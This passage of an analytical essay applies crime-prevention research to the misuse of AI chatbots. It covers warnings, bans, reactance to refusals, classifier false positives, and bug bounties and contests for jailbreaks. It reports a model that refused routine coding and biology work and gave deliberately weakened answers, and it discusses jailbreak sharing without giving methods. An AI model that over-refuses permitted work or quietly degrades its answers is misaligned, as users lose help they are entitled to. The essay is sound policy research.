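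The evidence is mixed. When Safa and colleagues surveyed employees, both the certainty and severity of punishment were linked to attitudes towards breaking security rules, while removing excuses made no significant difference. But the survey measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and employees can lose their jobs, which is a harsher penalty than losing an account.

A warning mostly affects people who are close to changing their minds. Suppose again that 1,000 people want the fake picture of the mayor and would spend between zero and ten minutes on it. If a warning deters each of them as much as two extra minutes of work would, about 200 drop out. The warning hardly affects the campaign worker, because he would spend a week on the picture and already knows the rules.

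### Warnings on the way to a pornography site

The people in one series of experiments were much like curious users. Prichard, Wortley and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of automated messages on internet users*, used a fake fitness website called GetFit, which they advertised on social media to young Australian men. The site had real articles on bodybuilding and a fake advert for "barely legal" pornography, which the researchers used as a stand-in for child sexual abuse material for legal and ethical reasons. Some of the visitors who clicked on the advert went straight to the pornography site's entrance page. The others, chosen at random, first saw a warning that filled the screen. The researchers counted how many tried to go in. (Nobody got any further, because the site then claimed to be down for maintenance.)

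*Warning messages to prevent illegal sharing of sexual images* (Prichard, Scanlan and Krone, 2022) repeated the experiment with a fake site that offered free pornography to men who uploaded their own sexual images of a woman. *The effect of therapeutic and deterrent messages on Internet users* (Prichard, Wortley and colleagues, 2024) returned to "barely legal" pornography and compared a threat with messages encouraging people to seek help.

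| Trial | Participants | Tried to enter without a warning | Tried to enter after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, "barely legal" pornography | 419 | 73% | 48% to 62%, depending on the message |
| 2022, uploading images of women | 528 | 60% | 43% with text, 38% with an added animation |
| 2024, "barely legal" pornography | 474 | About 75% | 35% to 47%, depending on the message |

In the first trial, the most effective messages were that police can trace internet addresses and that viewing the material may be illegal and lead to arrest. Warnings about harm to the viewer or to the women in the pictures seemed less effective. The tracing message is mainly about the certainty of being caught, and the arrest message is closer to the severity of punishment. They did almost equally well, so the trial doesn't settle which matters more. In 2024 the offers of help also worked, which suggests that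 fear isn't the only reason people turn back.

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime-prevention programmes, classes these warnings as effective. The random assignment makes the basic result convincing, but the comparison group saw no extra page. A blank page with a "continue" button might also have deterred some people by interrupting them and requiring another click. The trials ended at the entrance page, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a man who turned back then went to a different pornography site.

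### Millions of warnings on Pornhub

A much larger project ran on Pornhub in the UK. From February 2021, anyone who searched for terms the site associated with child sexual abuse material saw a warning. From March 2022, a chatbot with scripted replies appeared alongside the warning and directed people to a confidential support service. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, counted about 4.4 million warnings in total.

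The share of searches that triggered a warning fell from about 10 in 10,000 in July 2021, before the chatbot, to 8 in 10,000 a year later. When the site switched the chatbot off in July 2023 and kept the warning, the share was nearly 9 in 10,000. This suggests the chatbot helped a little, although the site had also changed the wording of the warning in May and June of that year. Scanlan and colleagues had no data from before the first warning, so they couldn't measure the effect of the warning itself.

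Almost 82 per cent of the roughly 2.2 million browsing sessions that received a warning received only one. Scanlan and colleagues call this the "desist" group. The figure may overstate deterrence, because some of the search terms were ambiguous and a person looking for something legal might not have repeated the search anyway. A "session" was also a browser cookie, which could last for months or disappear when somebody browsed privately, so one persistent person who cleared his cookies could appear in the data as several people who had stopped. Scanlan and colleagues acknowledge the double-counting but think the pattern is too large for it to explain entirely.

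According to the evaluation, 5,637 sessions continued whatever the warning said. That is 0.26 per cent of the sessions that received a warning, although the evaluation elsewhere gives 0.15 per cent.

The site displayed the chatbot's offer of help about 2.8 million times, but only 1,656 people asked it for more information, or one for every 1,700 displays. People whose first action was a forbidden search usually stayed on the site, though, and watched about as many videos as others who had received a warning. Legal material was one click away, which probably made it easier to give up the search. An image generator that offers a cartoon after refusing a request also relies on an easy alternative.

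Warnings look less effective in interviews with people whom police later arrested. In *Pathways and Prevention for Indecent Images of Children Offending*, most participants had never seen a warning, and those who had said they ignored it or closed the page. One said, "I carried on." These interviews are good evidence that warnings fail on some committed people, but they can't show how often, because anyone whom a warning stopped early on would be much less likely to be arrested.

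### Hackers who are already inside

Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) studied hackers who had already broken into a computer, and so had gone further than the visitors to GetFit. They set up decoy computers, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another, and only some of these showed intruders a warning banner. Across 1,058 incidents in the first experiment and 3,768 in the second, the banner didn't make intruders leave at once or reduce the number of intrusions, but it did make the intrusions shorter.

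Intruders who saw a warning banner were over 20 per cent more likely to end a session sooner, according to *Study finds that warning banners deter hackers*, a summary by START, the research consortium that helped to fund the work. Maimon argued that intruders can do much less damage in five minutes than in ten. He made an exception for government and bank networks, which attract more sophisticated hackers.

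Later experiments were less encouraging. In one that used 300 internet addresses at an American university, the banner had no effect on how much intruders with an administrator's login explored the system, as the Crime and Justice Research Alliance reports. There is also a more basic doubt. Moneva, Leukfeldt and Klijnsoon (2022), in *Alerting Consciences to Reduce Cybercrime*, pass on the criticism that many of the "intruders" in such studies may have been bots, which have no conscience and don't fear arrest. (A warning on a chatbot would be equally useless against an automated attack.)

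Researchers have rigorously tested few other measures of this kind. *What Works in Situational Cybercrime Prevention?* (2021), a review by the Dutch criminology institute NSCR, included only studies with a before-and-after measurement and a comparison group. All the qualifying studies examined warning banners, and their results were mixed.

### Adverts for people who want to attack a website

A denial-of-service attack floods a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Services called booters sell these attacks for a few dollars a month, often to teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Many customers wrongly believe that buying an attack is legal, and a warning could correct that belief.

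Between December 2017 and June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts that appeared when people in the UK searched for denial-of-service attacks for hire. The adverts said that these attacks were illegal. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) recounts earlier research which found that attacks on UK targets stopped growing for about six months, while attacks on other countries continued to rise. The campaign cost only a few thousand pounds, and its effect disappeared soon after the adverts stopped.

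Dutch police then tried to improve the wording. Moneva and colleagues rotated four kinds of advert among people under 35, or of unknown age, who searched for related terms. One threatened punishment, one gave information, one pointed to legal alternatives, and one appealed to how other players would feel ("DDoS ruins it for everyone"). The social appeal drew significantly more clicks than the others. But clicks measure interest and don't show whether an advert deterred anyone. Somebody might click and then order the attack, or read the advert, change his mind and never click.

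Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, tested whether such adverts reduced the attacks themselves. They studied seven campaigns in six European countries and used six similar countries without adverts for comparison. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in the country with adverts:

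effect = (after − before, with adverts) − (after − before, without adverts)

Anything that affects every country equally, such as school holidays, cancels out. Five of the seven campaigns had no statistically significant effect. Attacks fell by 36 per cent during the Portuguese campaign and rose by 30 per cent during one of the Dutch ones.

These results cast doubt on the British success, but they don't prove that the adverts were useless. Moneva and Leukfeldt could count attacks only by the victim's location. Records from one booter suggest that just under half of the attacks on Dutch targets came from inside the Netherlands. An advert that deterred a fifth of Dutch attackers would therefore have cut attacks on the country by about a tenth, and the estimates were too imprecise to detect a change that small.

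Moneva and Leukfeldt also point out that British police were visiting young people at home during the same period and inviting them to workshops. If the visits made the difference, that would fit the argument that certainty of detection deters, because a teenager who gets a visit learns that the police have identified him, while one who sees an advert learns only that they disapprove.

Police later combined closures with warnings on a much larger scale. In December 2022 they seized the websites of 48 of the largest booters and redirected visitors to a page about the law. The National Crime Agency had also set up fake booters, which showed a warning to anyone who registered. Vu and colleagues found that attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent, but the effect lasted six weeks at most. A second round of seizures in May 2023 had little effect. The first fall can't be attributed to warnings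 alone, because half of the working booters had just gone offline.

### Showing people that somebody is watching

When police closed a booter called DigitalStress, the National Crime Agency sent its users a message that ended, "We are watching you. Is it worth it?" This was a direct attempt to convince them they would be caught. The agency's account doesn't include any results from the message.

*Reducing sexual predation and victimization through warnings and awareness among high-risk users* (Takano, Nishiguchi and Toriumi, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a gentler message on Pigg Party, a Japanese app where people, mostly young women, chat through cartoon characters. Each day, a machine-learning model estimated which players were most likely to break the rules against sexual grooming or to be groomed. Takano and colleagues had randomly divided all the players into two groups. Between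 February and June 2022, they messaged up to 200 high-risk players a day in one group and did not message equally high-risk players in the other. The message said that the player's behaviour resembled that of people who had previously had trouble, and it repeated three rules about contact details, meetings and photographs.

Women who received the message broke the rules 22 per cent less often than the comparison group in the first two weeks. The difference was still 14 per cent in weeks nine to twelve, but after that it was no longer significant. Men's behaviour didn't change at any point. A second message reduced rule-breaking among women for about four weeks, and a third had no detectable effect on anybody, either because people had got used to the messages or because only stubborn users received three.

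The trial shows that a simple message inside a working product can have an effect for months. It is weaker evidence about deterrence, because the message went to possible victims as well as possible predators. A girl who sends her photograph to a man who has manipulated her also breaks the rules. The women may have been protecting themselves, and Takano and colleagues doubt that the hint of monitoring affected likely offenders.

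Warning signs in a Dutch university study hall also influenced potential victims of theft. In *Laptop Theft in a University Setting can be Avoided with Warnings*, Nadeem and Junger (2019) put up signs that told people not to leave their belongings unattended. Before the signs, 83 of 110 people who got up left their laptop behind, and afterwards 65 of 110 did. They didn't measure theft, despite the paper's title, and had no second hall for comparison. They also describe an earlier study in which signs with pictures of watching eyes reduced bicycle theft on a campus, though the thefts moved to places without signs.

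### Would the same warnings work on a chatbot?

The men on GetFit had come for something else and clicked on a link, much as a curious user types a forbidden request to see what happens. Chatbot users are often signed in, so a claim that the company has noticed them is easier to believe than a claim that police might trace an IP address.

But the GetFit warnings concerned the sexual abuse of children and raised the possibility of arrest. A chatbot's warning will often be about a company rule, and the worst it can threaten is a closed account. A refusal also already tells the user that the request isn't allowed, so a warning on top of it brings less news. Kireyev's chat logs suggest that a refusal by itself puts off only a minority of people. And GetFit's visitors saw the warning once. Someone who used a chatbot every day might stop reading its warnings within a week, as the third message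 on Pigg Party suggests. (Some people may even treat a warning as a dare, which is a separate matter.)

The results probably carry over best to requests that could hurt a real person and where the law backs up the warning. The behavior in the 2022 trial, men uploading sexual images of women, is fairly close to what people did with Grok. The angry resident might hesitate if the image generator displayed a warning that a fake arrest photograph could be defamatory and that his account was linked to it. The results carry over worst to people who jailbreak a chatbot for fun, since they mostly believe, often correctly, that they are doing no harm. Even for requests that could hurt someone, the percentages from these studies are not reliable estimates of how much warnings would reduce AI misuse.

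A company could test inexpensively whether warnings deter casual misuse. After a user's first refused request for a picture of a real person, it could randomly show them a warning, a plain page with a "continue" button, or nothing. It would then count the user's further attempts across all chats over the next month. The plain page would separate the effect of the warning's words from the effect of the interruption, which the GetFit trials couldn't do.

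### What AI companies do

Every large AI company has a usage policy, but people accept it when they sign up and may never read it. Situational measures are meant to work immediately before the act, so a policy accepted months earlier is a weak reminder when someone asks for the picture of the mayor.

OpenAI took a more direct approach in September 2024 with its new o1 model, which worked through problems step by step before answering. The company hid the full reasoning and emailed some users who tried to make the model reveal it, telling them to stop or risk losing access. The emails conveyed a high certainty of detection, because they showed that OpenAI had noticed a particular attempt. They also went to people who said they had only mentioned the model's reasoning in passing. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published whether the recipients stopped.

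Musk's warning to Grok users in early January 2026 sounded severe, but users could see hundreds of public requests go unpunished, and the abuse was still going on days later. Nobody knows how much abuse there would have been without the warning.

Companies also suspend accounts, and some publish figures. Anthropic, for example, reports how many accounts it bans and how many appeals succeed. These totals are useful for holding a company to account, but they are weak evidence about deterrence. Bans could rise because of more misuse, better detection or one large batch of spam accounts, and the totals don't include people who decided against misuse.

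Referral to the police is the most severe step. OpenAI said in August 2025 that its reviewers might refer a case if they saw an imminent threat of serious physical harm to other people. A joke picture falls far short of that threshold. Police make a similar distinction with booters. Vu and colleagues note that police tend to prosecute the operators and warn the customers, many of whom they believe are children.

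### Wrongful bans and easy new accounts

When a chatbot has many users and serious misuse is rare, even an accurate detector can lead to many wrongful penalties. Suppose that 10 million people use a chatbot and one in a thousand seriously misuses it. A detector that catches 90 per cent of those 10,000 people and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others would flag 9,000 people correctly and 9,990 by mistake. If every flagged account were banned, more than half of the bans would be wrong.

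Google even suspended the account for a Norwegian police advert campaign, one of those Moneva and Leukfeldt studied, for allegedly circumventing its systems.

Companies reply that they can have a person check serious cases, allow appeals and warn people before banning them. Warning people first is probably the most useful of these for casual misuse, because an unnecessary warning is a nuisance, while somebody wrongly banned can lose years of saved work. Pigg Party's message is a good model. Its designers knew they couldn't tell predators from victims, so they wrote one text that was fair to both and accused nobody.

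Bans are also easy to get round, since a person can often open a new account with another email address. This matters less for casual users than it may seem. The woman with the joke gave up after two attempts and wouldn't register again to make a third. The campaign worker did open a second account, so the ban only delayed him briefly. Asking for a phone number or an identity document would lengthen the delay, but everybody else would have to provide the same information. People who pay, or who have built their work around one account, lose the most from a ban, and they may be the least likely to want a conflict with the company.

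A ban may also deter people other than the banned user. Takano and colleagues cite earlier research on an avatar chat service, where users broke the rules less after seeing a friend lose an account. On a social network such as X, other users can see that an account is gone, but they can't see a suspension from a private chatbot. That suspension deters only the suspended user unless that person tells others.

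### The cost to privacy

To raise the real chance of detection, a company has to look at what people write, and people write to chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. Secret monitoring can catch misuse but doesn't deter it, because people can't respond to a risk they don't know about. Visible monitoring may deter the angry resident, but it may also stop someone from asking how to leave a violent partner.

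The usual reply is that software does most of the reading and staff see only a small number of flagged conversations. Anthropic also summarises conversations and analyses the summaries together, which limits what a person has to read. These measures reduce the intrusion, but users have to trust the company's account of them.

Pigg Party goes further by telling users when they first start a conversation that it monitors them. Japan's constitution protects the secrecy of communications, so for the trial Takano and colleagues analysed patterns such as who contacted whom and how often, rather than what people wrote. Players who received the message used the app on as many days as players who didn't, so there was no sign that it drove people away. A chatbot company would struggle to copy this approach because its users mostly talk to the model and not to each other, which leaves the text as the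 main thing to examine.

Targeted warnings need some oversight too. Collins (2019), writing for the University of Cambridge about the British adverts, noted that wider use of the tactic raised the question of who would hold the police accountable. The same question applies to a company that decides which users to warn and what to tell them. The company may be tempted to exaggerate how closely it watches, as the National Crime Agency did in a way with its fake booters. A bluff is unlikely to work on curious users, who would soon test it and tell other people if nothing happened.

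## Can restrictions provoke the behaviour they are meant to stop?

A user who tests whether a company is bluffing about monitoring is reacting to the restriction itself, and may want nothing else from the chatbot. There is fairly good evidence that language that sounds controlling annoys people. There is much weaker evidence that this annoyance makes people break rules they would otherwise have followed, and nobody seems to have measured this directly for chatbots. Wrongly blocked requests are the most likely source of trouble, because there can be many of them and the people who sent them have a legitimate complaint.

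### Wortley's critique

Richard Wortley studied prisons and pubs and noticed that crowding, discomfort and rude treatment provoked violence in both. In *Classification of Techniques for Controlling Situational Precipitators of Crime* (2001), he argued that a setting affects what people stand to gain or lose from crime, which situational prevention had always studied, and can also induce them to commit crimes they would not otherwise have considered.

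Wortley called these inducements precipitators and described four kinds. Prompts put an idea into someone's head, as when a shopper sees another person shoplifting. Pressures come from other people, such as friends who all steal. Permissibility makes a rule easier to ignore, for example when everyone else seems to be breaking it. Provocations cause stress or frustration, and his examples include equipment that fails and services that don't work.

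Prompts, pressures, permissions and provocations all have plausible counterparts in AI. The altered photographs in Grok's public replies could prompt anyone who saw them to try the same, and a friend's dare is a pressure. A refusal that makes no sense may lead someone to take the next one less seriously, which is a kind of permission. A blocked request can provoke a user through frustration, as any service that doesn't work can.

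In Wortley's model, precipitators first make a person ready to offend, and the person then weighs effort, risk and reward. A single measure can therefore both deter and provoke, since a heavy lock adds effort but may also annoy the person looking at it. Wortley called obtrusive measures such as bolts, anti-robbery screens and dictatorial notices "hard", and thought they might challenge a committed offender to try harder. "Soft" measures remove the inducement before anyone notices it. A model's flat refusal is hard in this sense, while leaving certain images out of its training data is soft.

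### What Cornish and Clarke accepted

Cornish and Clarke agreed with Wortley that controls can backfire. They wrote that even mundane offenders, who are mostly law-abiding, may take petty, dictatorial or plainly unenforceable rules as a challenge. They disagreed with him about how often this happens, because they doubted that a provocation has much effect without an existing motive.

They also thought that one good opportunity can be enough for a motivated person, whereas a provocation usually has to be repeated many times before it makes anyone ready to offend. So they placed the provocations family after effort, risk and reward in their table, and said the order gave some indication of each family's importance.

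Cornish and Clarke named five conditions that make provocations important: an inescapable setting, a matter central to the person's life, a threat to life or limb, repetition, and a final push to someone who already has a motive. The woman who wanted a joke picture of the mayor meets none of these. A biologist or programmer whose chatbot blocks ordinary work several times a day meets at least two, repetition and a matter central to their life. If the employer pays for only one chatbot, the setting is also hard to escape. On this theory, heavy, legitimate users are the most likely to be provoked, and some of them have the skill to find a jailbreak.

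### Psychological reactance

Psychologists have a more specific explanation of why a restriction might backfire. In 1966, Jack Brehm proposed that people experience reactance when they feel that a freedom is threatened or lost. *A 50-year review of psychological reactance theory* describes reactance as a state that motivates people to restore the freedom. They might do the forbidden thing, want it more, or get angry with whoever forbade it. In Brehm's theory, people experience reactance only if they believed they had the freedom, so a chatbot that refuses something it did last week should cause more reactance than one that has always refused it.

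Most of the experiments test wording. Researchers show some people a message that orders them to do something and others a message that leaves the choice open, then measure how they respond. *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines 33 such studies. Controlling language increased both reactance (a correlation of 0.20) and anger (0.21). A correlation of 0.20 means that wording accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in reactance between people. The effect on each person is small, but it could still matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users.

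Anger in turn made messages less persuasive, with a correlation of −0.23. If wording affected persuasion only through anger, the two correlations would multiply to about −0.05, which is close to zero. Wording also works in other ways, such as by prompting critical thoughts about the message, so the true effect is probably larger. But the calculation shows that wording can affect what people do much less than it irritates them.

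*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) combined 35 results on health messages, covering 10,658 participants. It found broad support for the theory, but the results varied considerably between studies and with participants' age and gender. A single figure is therefore unlikely to hold for both teenagers playing with an image generator and nurses asking about drug doses.

A related meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, covers 52 studies of whether people are more likely to agree to a request, such as giving someone change for the bus, when they are told they are free to refuse. Telling them this increased compliance by 0.44 standard deviations, a medium-sized effect. The effect was stronger face to face, so it would probably be weaker in a chat window. A chatbot also can't honestly tell users that they are free to have something it is refusing them,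 but it could let them choose between two things it is willing to do.

These experiments are only partly comparable to chatbot refusals. A health poster that tells people to stop drinking leaves them free to drink, while a refusal takes the option away. A refusal might therefore produce more reactance than the poster, but it might also produce less, because a user can often get the option back within a minute by opening another chatbot.

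### Provocation or ordinary persistence?

Reactance implies that a refusal made someone want the answer more, or led them to try something they would never otherwise have asked for. Someone who repeats a refused request may simply still want the answer.

Provocation is easy to confuse with a prior inclination to misbehave. Cornish and Clarke give the example of a rowdy bar, which may provoke fights or may attract people who like fighting. Similarly, a chat log full of refusals and jailbreaks could mean that refusals provoke people to jailbreak, or that people who enjoy jailbreaking run into a lot of refusals.

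Kireyev's analysis of chat logs largely avoids this problem, because it compared people whose nearly identical requests got different replies. None of the thirteen comparisons clearly showed that a refusal made people more likely to continue. If refusals commonly provoked people into arguing with the chatbot, at least one comparison should probably have shown it.

This doesn't rule out that refusals provoke a minority of people. If a refusal makes ten people leave and provokes two, the average shows only that people leave. Kireyev also couldn't see what people did in a new chat or on another service. The extra resending that Deshmukh and colleagues found after refusals could be provocation, but ordinary persistence explains it just as well.

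Better evidence would come from people whose harmless requests a classifier blocked. If they later made harmful requests more often than similar people whose requests went through, the block would be the likely cause. A company could check this in its own records.

### Ninety-one mistakes in every hundred blocks

Even a good classifier can block far more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which 0.1 per cent are harmful. A classifier that blocks 95 per cent of the harmful requests and 1 per cent of the others would block 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

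- Harmful requests blocked: 1,000 × 0.95 = 950
- Harmless requests blocked: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- Share of blocks that are mistakes: 9,990 ÷ 10,940 = 91 per cent

The same arithmetic produces wrongful bans, but here it applies to every request, not just to the rare decision to close an account. The results depend heavily on the error rate. If the classifier wrongly flagged only 0.05 per cent of harmless requests, it would block about 500 of them, and mistakes would make up 34 per cent of all blocks. Anthropic's newest classifier for weapons-related questions refused about 0.05 per cent of real traffic, but it covers a narrow subject.

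On these figures, the classifier stops 950 harmful requests. To cancel out that benefit, the 9,990 mistaken blocks would have to provoke 950 harmful successes that would not otherwise have happened, or nearly one for every ten mistakes. That seems very unlikely, because most of these people wanted something harmless and will go on wanting it. If only 0.01 per cent of requests were harmful, though, the classifier would stop 95, and one harmful success for every 105 mistakes would cancel out the benefit. (This treats all harmful successes as equally bad and ignores the value of the answers that harmless users lost.) Provocation is therefore a more serious objection to a broad filter against a rare and minor harm than to a narrow filter against a grave one.

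A more likely problem is that people blocked by mistake will try to get round the classifier. Suppose one in ten of them does. That makes 999 attempts, more than the 950 the company would see if everyone whose harmful request was blocked tried again. Most people trying to get past the safeguard would then be after something harmless. Some of them would search for a jailbreak, vote for one that worked or post their own, and the resident who is angry about parking charges could find that jailbreak the next day.

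### Fable 5 comes back stricter

Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July 2026, Anthropic admitted that the repair would block more ordinary coding work. It had known before the original launch that its wide safety margin would frustrate people, and had accepted this to offer the model's other abilities widely.

*Fable's Return and Fallout*, a news article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users complained within days that the model had got worse since June. They said that it censored basic biology questions and restricted coding tasks more than before. Anthropic replied on X that some routine coding would fall back to Opus 4.8 for now, and that it would try to get better at distinguishing misuse from legitimate work over the following weeks.

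Brehm's theory predicts the strongest reaction in this situation, because programmers had lost something they remembered having three weeks earlier. The complaints about biology are harder to explain, because the new classifier targeted a cybersecurity technique and Fable 5 had restricted some biological questions from the start. Some users may have encountered an old restriction for the first time and thought it was new.

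The article doesn't say how many people complained or whether any of them turned to jailbreaks. Other subscribers were annoyed about usage limits, so general frustration with the product may have contributed to the complaints. The article is good evidence that false positives anger some paying customers, but it doesn't provide any that they lead to misuse.

### How to word a refusal

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 Americans to rate eight chatbot replies each. They gave every participant a motive to imagine, such as wanting classic jokes for a coffee-table book or wanting them to rework into something offensive. Each reply was a full answer, a flat refusal, a refusal with a reason, an offer of something related, or a partial answer that gave general information without usable details.

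People rated full answers highest, even when imagining a bad motive, and flat refusals lowest. Partial answers lowered ratings less than half as much as flat refusals did, and refusals with a reason came in between. The imagined motive affected ratings far less than whether the reply was what people expected. Zheng and colleagues also tested nine language models and found that they seldom gave partial answers. One reason may be that reward models, which score a model's answers during training, often ranked partial answers lowest.

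Zheng and colleagues define partial answers as replies that appear cooperative but are deliberately vague and never state a refusal. A person who doesn't know that something is missing has no restriction to react against, but also has no reason to look for the answer elsewhere, which could be dangerous when the missing part is a safety warning. Hidden restrictions can also anger people who discover them. At its launch, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker answers about how to build powerful AI models, a practice DeepLearning.AI's article calls controversial. Telling users about a block and passing the request to another model, as Anthropic did for cybersecurity, is more honest.

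Giving a reason for a refusal helps only if refusals are rare. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a chatbot's prewritten responses to 18 questions. The chatbot refused none, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and either gave a reason or didn't. When it refused two, giving a reason raised satisfaction with the refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When it refused four, the rise from 1.24 to 1.41 was not statistically significant.

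Even 1.91 is a poor score, and participants were happier with false answers than with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate. The refusals were about lack of knowledge ("I found conflicting information"), not safety, so nobody had reason to feel accused, and a safety refusal might annoy people more. Still, if the pattern holds, a company with an overactive classifier can't fix the problem with politer messages and would do better to reduce the classifier's mistakes.

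The reason itself may also matter. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) cites research by Pattison and colleagues on "blind refusal", in which models decline to help people get round a rule whether it is just, unjust or absurd. In Wortley's terms, a chatbot that defends an absurd rule gives its users an excuse to ignore sensible rules as well.

Refusals can do the most damage to people in distress, who come closest to Cornish and Clarke's condition about life and limb. Earlier research had found that refusals could leave such users feeling abandoned. Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Single Turn*, surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed 16 of them. The users rated refusals as slightly more harmful than neutral, and the professionals rated them almost exactly neutral. These ratings look surprisingly mild,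 because most of the survey's examples came from complaints in the news and on Reddit. Participants wanted chatbots to explain their limits before a conversation reached them, and to keep offering support after declining a request. Advance notice should also reduce reactance, because users would not expect a freedom that a refusal then takes away.

None of these researchers measured whether people later tried to get round a refusal. Zheng and colleagues and Nahar and colleagues used fixed replies that participants could only rate. Kireyev recorded what people did next but didn't compare different wordings. So there is evidence that wording affects annoyance, and separate evidence about what people do after a refusal, but nothing connects the two. A flat refusal might work better on someone with a bad motive, since a friendly partial answer could encourage another question.

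### "Users Are Not the Enemy"

Some critics object to putting ordinary users in a threat model at all. The best-known version comes from *Users Are Not the Enemy* (1999), in which Anne Adams and Angela Sasse used questionnaires and interviews to find out why employees broke their organisations' password rules. Security departments tended to blame carelessness. Adams and Sasse found that many of the rules were incompatible with people's work, and that nobody had explained the threats to them. Employees who had to remember several passwords and change them often wrote them down or chose weak ones. The rules therefore caused some of the insecure behaviour that the departments complained about, and the departments took that behaviour as proof that users needed stricter rules.

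A chatbot company could get into the same cycle. Its classifier blocks ordinary work, some people look for ways around it, and the company treats the rise in jailbreak attempts as a reason to tighten the classifier.

Adams and Sasse's lesson applies much better to the programmer whose debugging request set off a filter than to the campaign worker who wants a fake picture of the mayor. Employees mostly share their employer's interest in keeping intruders out, and break the rules to get their work done. The campaign worker doesn't share the AI company's interest, and explaining the restriction wouldn't change that.

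Suspicion of users can also discourage useful research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies' terms of service, and the threat of losing an account, deter independent researchers from testing models for safety problems. A researcher checking whether an image generator will make fake arrest photographs has to request some, and that request looks the same as one from a person who wants to post them. If a company punishes everyone who makes such requests, it will hear about fewer of its models' failures.

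Restrictions also affect everyone else. Grosse and Ebert concluded from their survey that companies need to defend against jailbreaks, but questioned whether jailbreaking should be treated only as a security problem when so many people do it out of curiosity or for fun. If nine in ten blocks are mistakes, a message that accuses the user of trying to cause harm will usually be wrong.

Defenders of threat modelling reply that a threat model describes conduct without assigning guilt. A designer who expects a million people to paste a jailbreak isn't accusing any of them, just as an engineer who puts a railing on a bridge isn't calling pedestrians clumsy. Cornish and Clarke similarly called their unidentified offender a "helpful fiction", because it kept attention on the setting.

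This is a good defence of the document, but users never read it. They see refusals, warnings and account suspensions, any of which can imply that they are guilty, whatever the designers intended. The defence works only if the company also applies the distinction in the product. It can block a picture without commenting on the person who asked for it, and reserve penalties for people who have repeatedly tried to do harm, since an attempt to get round a refusal is such weak evidence of motive.

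### Lawful outlets for curiosity

A company can also give people a permitted way to test its limits. The provocation Wortley describes would then be weaker, because people who see a restriction as a challenge could take it up with permission.

Bug bounties pay people who report flaws privately, but they haven't always covered what curious users find. When OpenAI opened its bounty programme in April 2023, it excluded jailbreaks. In 2025 it offered $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of GPT-5's biology safeguards, but people had to apply and sign a confidentiality agreement. Through its programme for Fable 5 on the bounty platform HackerOne, Anthropic invites security researchers to submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks. A casual user who discovers that an image generator will depict the mayor in handcuffs isn't a security researcher and hasn't found a cybersecurity flaw, so none of these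 programmes is meant for that discovery.

Public contests are easier to enter. At the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2023, more than 2,000 people took turns attacking models from several companies, with 50 minutes each at a laptop. That is closer to the time a casual user would spend than the 11 hours participants averaged in Anthropic's public challenge. Contests offer a puzzle, an audience and sometimes money, which covers most of what the enthusiasts studied by Inie and colleagues said they enjoyed. But each contest lasts only a few days or weeks, so it gives curious users no outlet for the rest of the year.

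Safe harbours protect people who test a system without an invitation. Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue people who do research in good faith and follow the company's rules for disclosing flaws (a legal safe harbour), and not to suspend their accounts for that research (a technical one). They suggested that independent bodies such as universities could help decide who qualifies, or that companies could offer a transparent appeal, to stop companies from protecting only researchers they like.

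A safe harbour could cover a hobbyist as well as a professor if it depends on what people do with their findings rather than where they work. It would be harder to apply to someone who was only playing and never meant to report anything. A company's promise also doesn't bind prosecutors or third parties, such as a mayor whose face appears in an image.

### Do outlets replace public release or add to it?

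In July 2026 a prominent jailbreaker decided to disclose a new method to the companies instead of the public. Unlike the secrecy around the "Anarchy" prompts on Discord, this keeps the method from copiers and still lets developers fix the flaw. However, this is only one decision, and someone already well known has less to gain from another public post than a newcomer does.

An outlet can replace public release when a finder must choose between the two. A confidentiality agreement forces that choice, and so does a bounty that pays only for unpublished flaws. Money probably matters more to professionals. A company could offer a finder who wants attention public credit and permission to publish after the repair, which is normal practice in computer security. The finder would still get an audience, but the published method would no longer work for anyone who copied it.

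Outlets such as contests may also add to the supply of jailbreaks by drawing in people who would never have looked for one. Participants learn what works and keep that knowledge after the contest ends. How far the knowledge spreads depends heavily on the contest's design. Musk invited people to break Grok's image moderation and post their results as public replies, so other users could learn from every success. A private submission form would have collected the same information without spreading it.

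Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger. A company could open a bounty for one of two similar models, wait some months before opening one for the other, and count the working jailbreaks for each that appeared in public. A rise in private reports alone would prove little, because the extra reports could come from new finders while existing finders kept posting publicly.

For most curious users, a harmless game may be a better outlet than any bounty. Gandalf's players could at worst learn a made-up password. The game's records can't show whether they then left real chatbots alone or tried out on them what they had learned.

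## Is it worth stopping casual users if others get through?

People who give up on one chatbot can switch to another, or download a model that has no safeguards. A company that makes its own product harder to misuse may therefore only send them elsewhere. It may also be focusing on the wrong people, because the most serious harm would probably come from determined attackers, who can get past obstacles that stop almost everyone else.

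Criminologists have looked for decades for evidence that people blocked in one place move to another, and they have found less of it than most people expect, although software makes moving unusually easy. Determined attackers are a more serious problem, but how much they weaken the case for stopping casual users depends on the harm. They weaken it most where one success may be enough for a catastrophe. Abusive images of real people do more damage the more of them there are, so stopping casual users reduces the harm even if determined attackers get through.

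### Does blocked crime move elsewhere?

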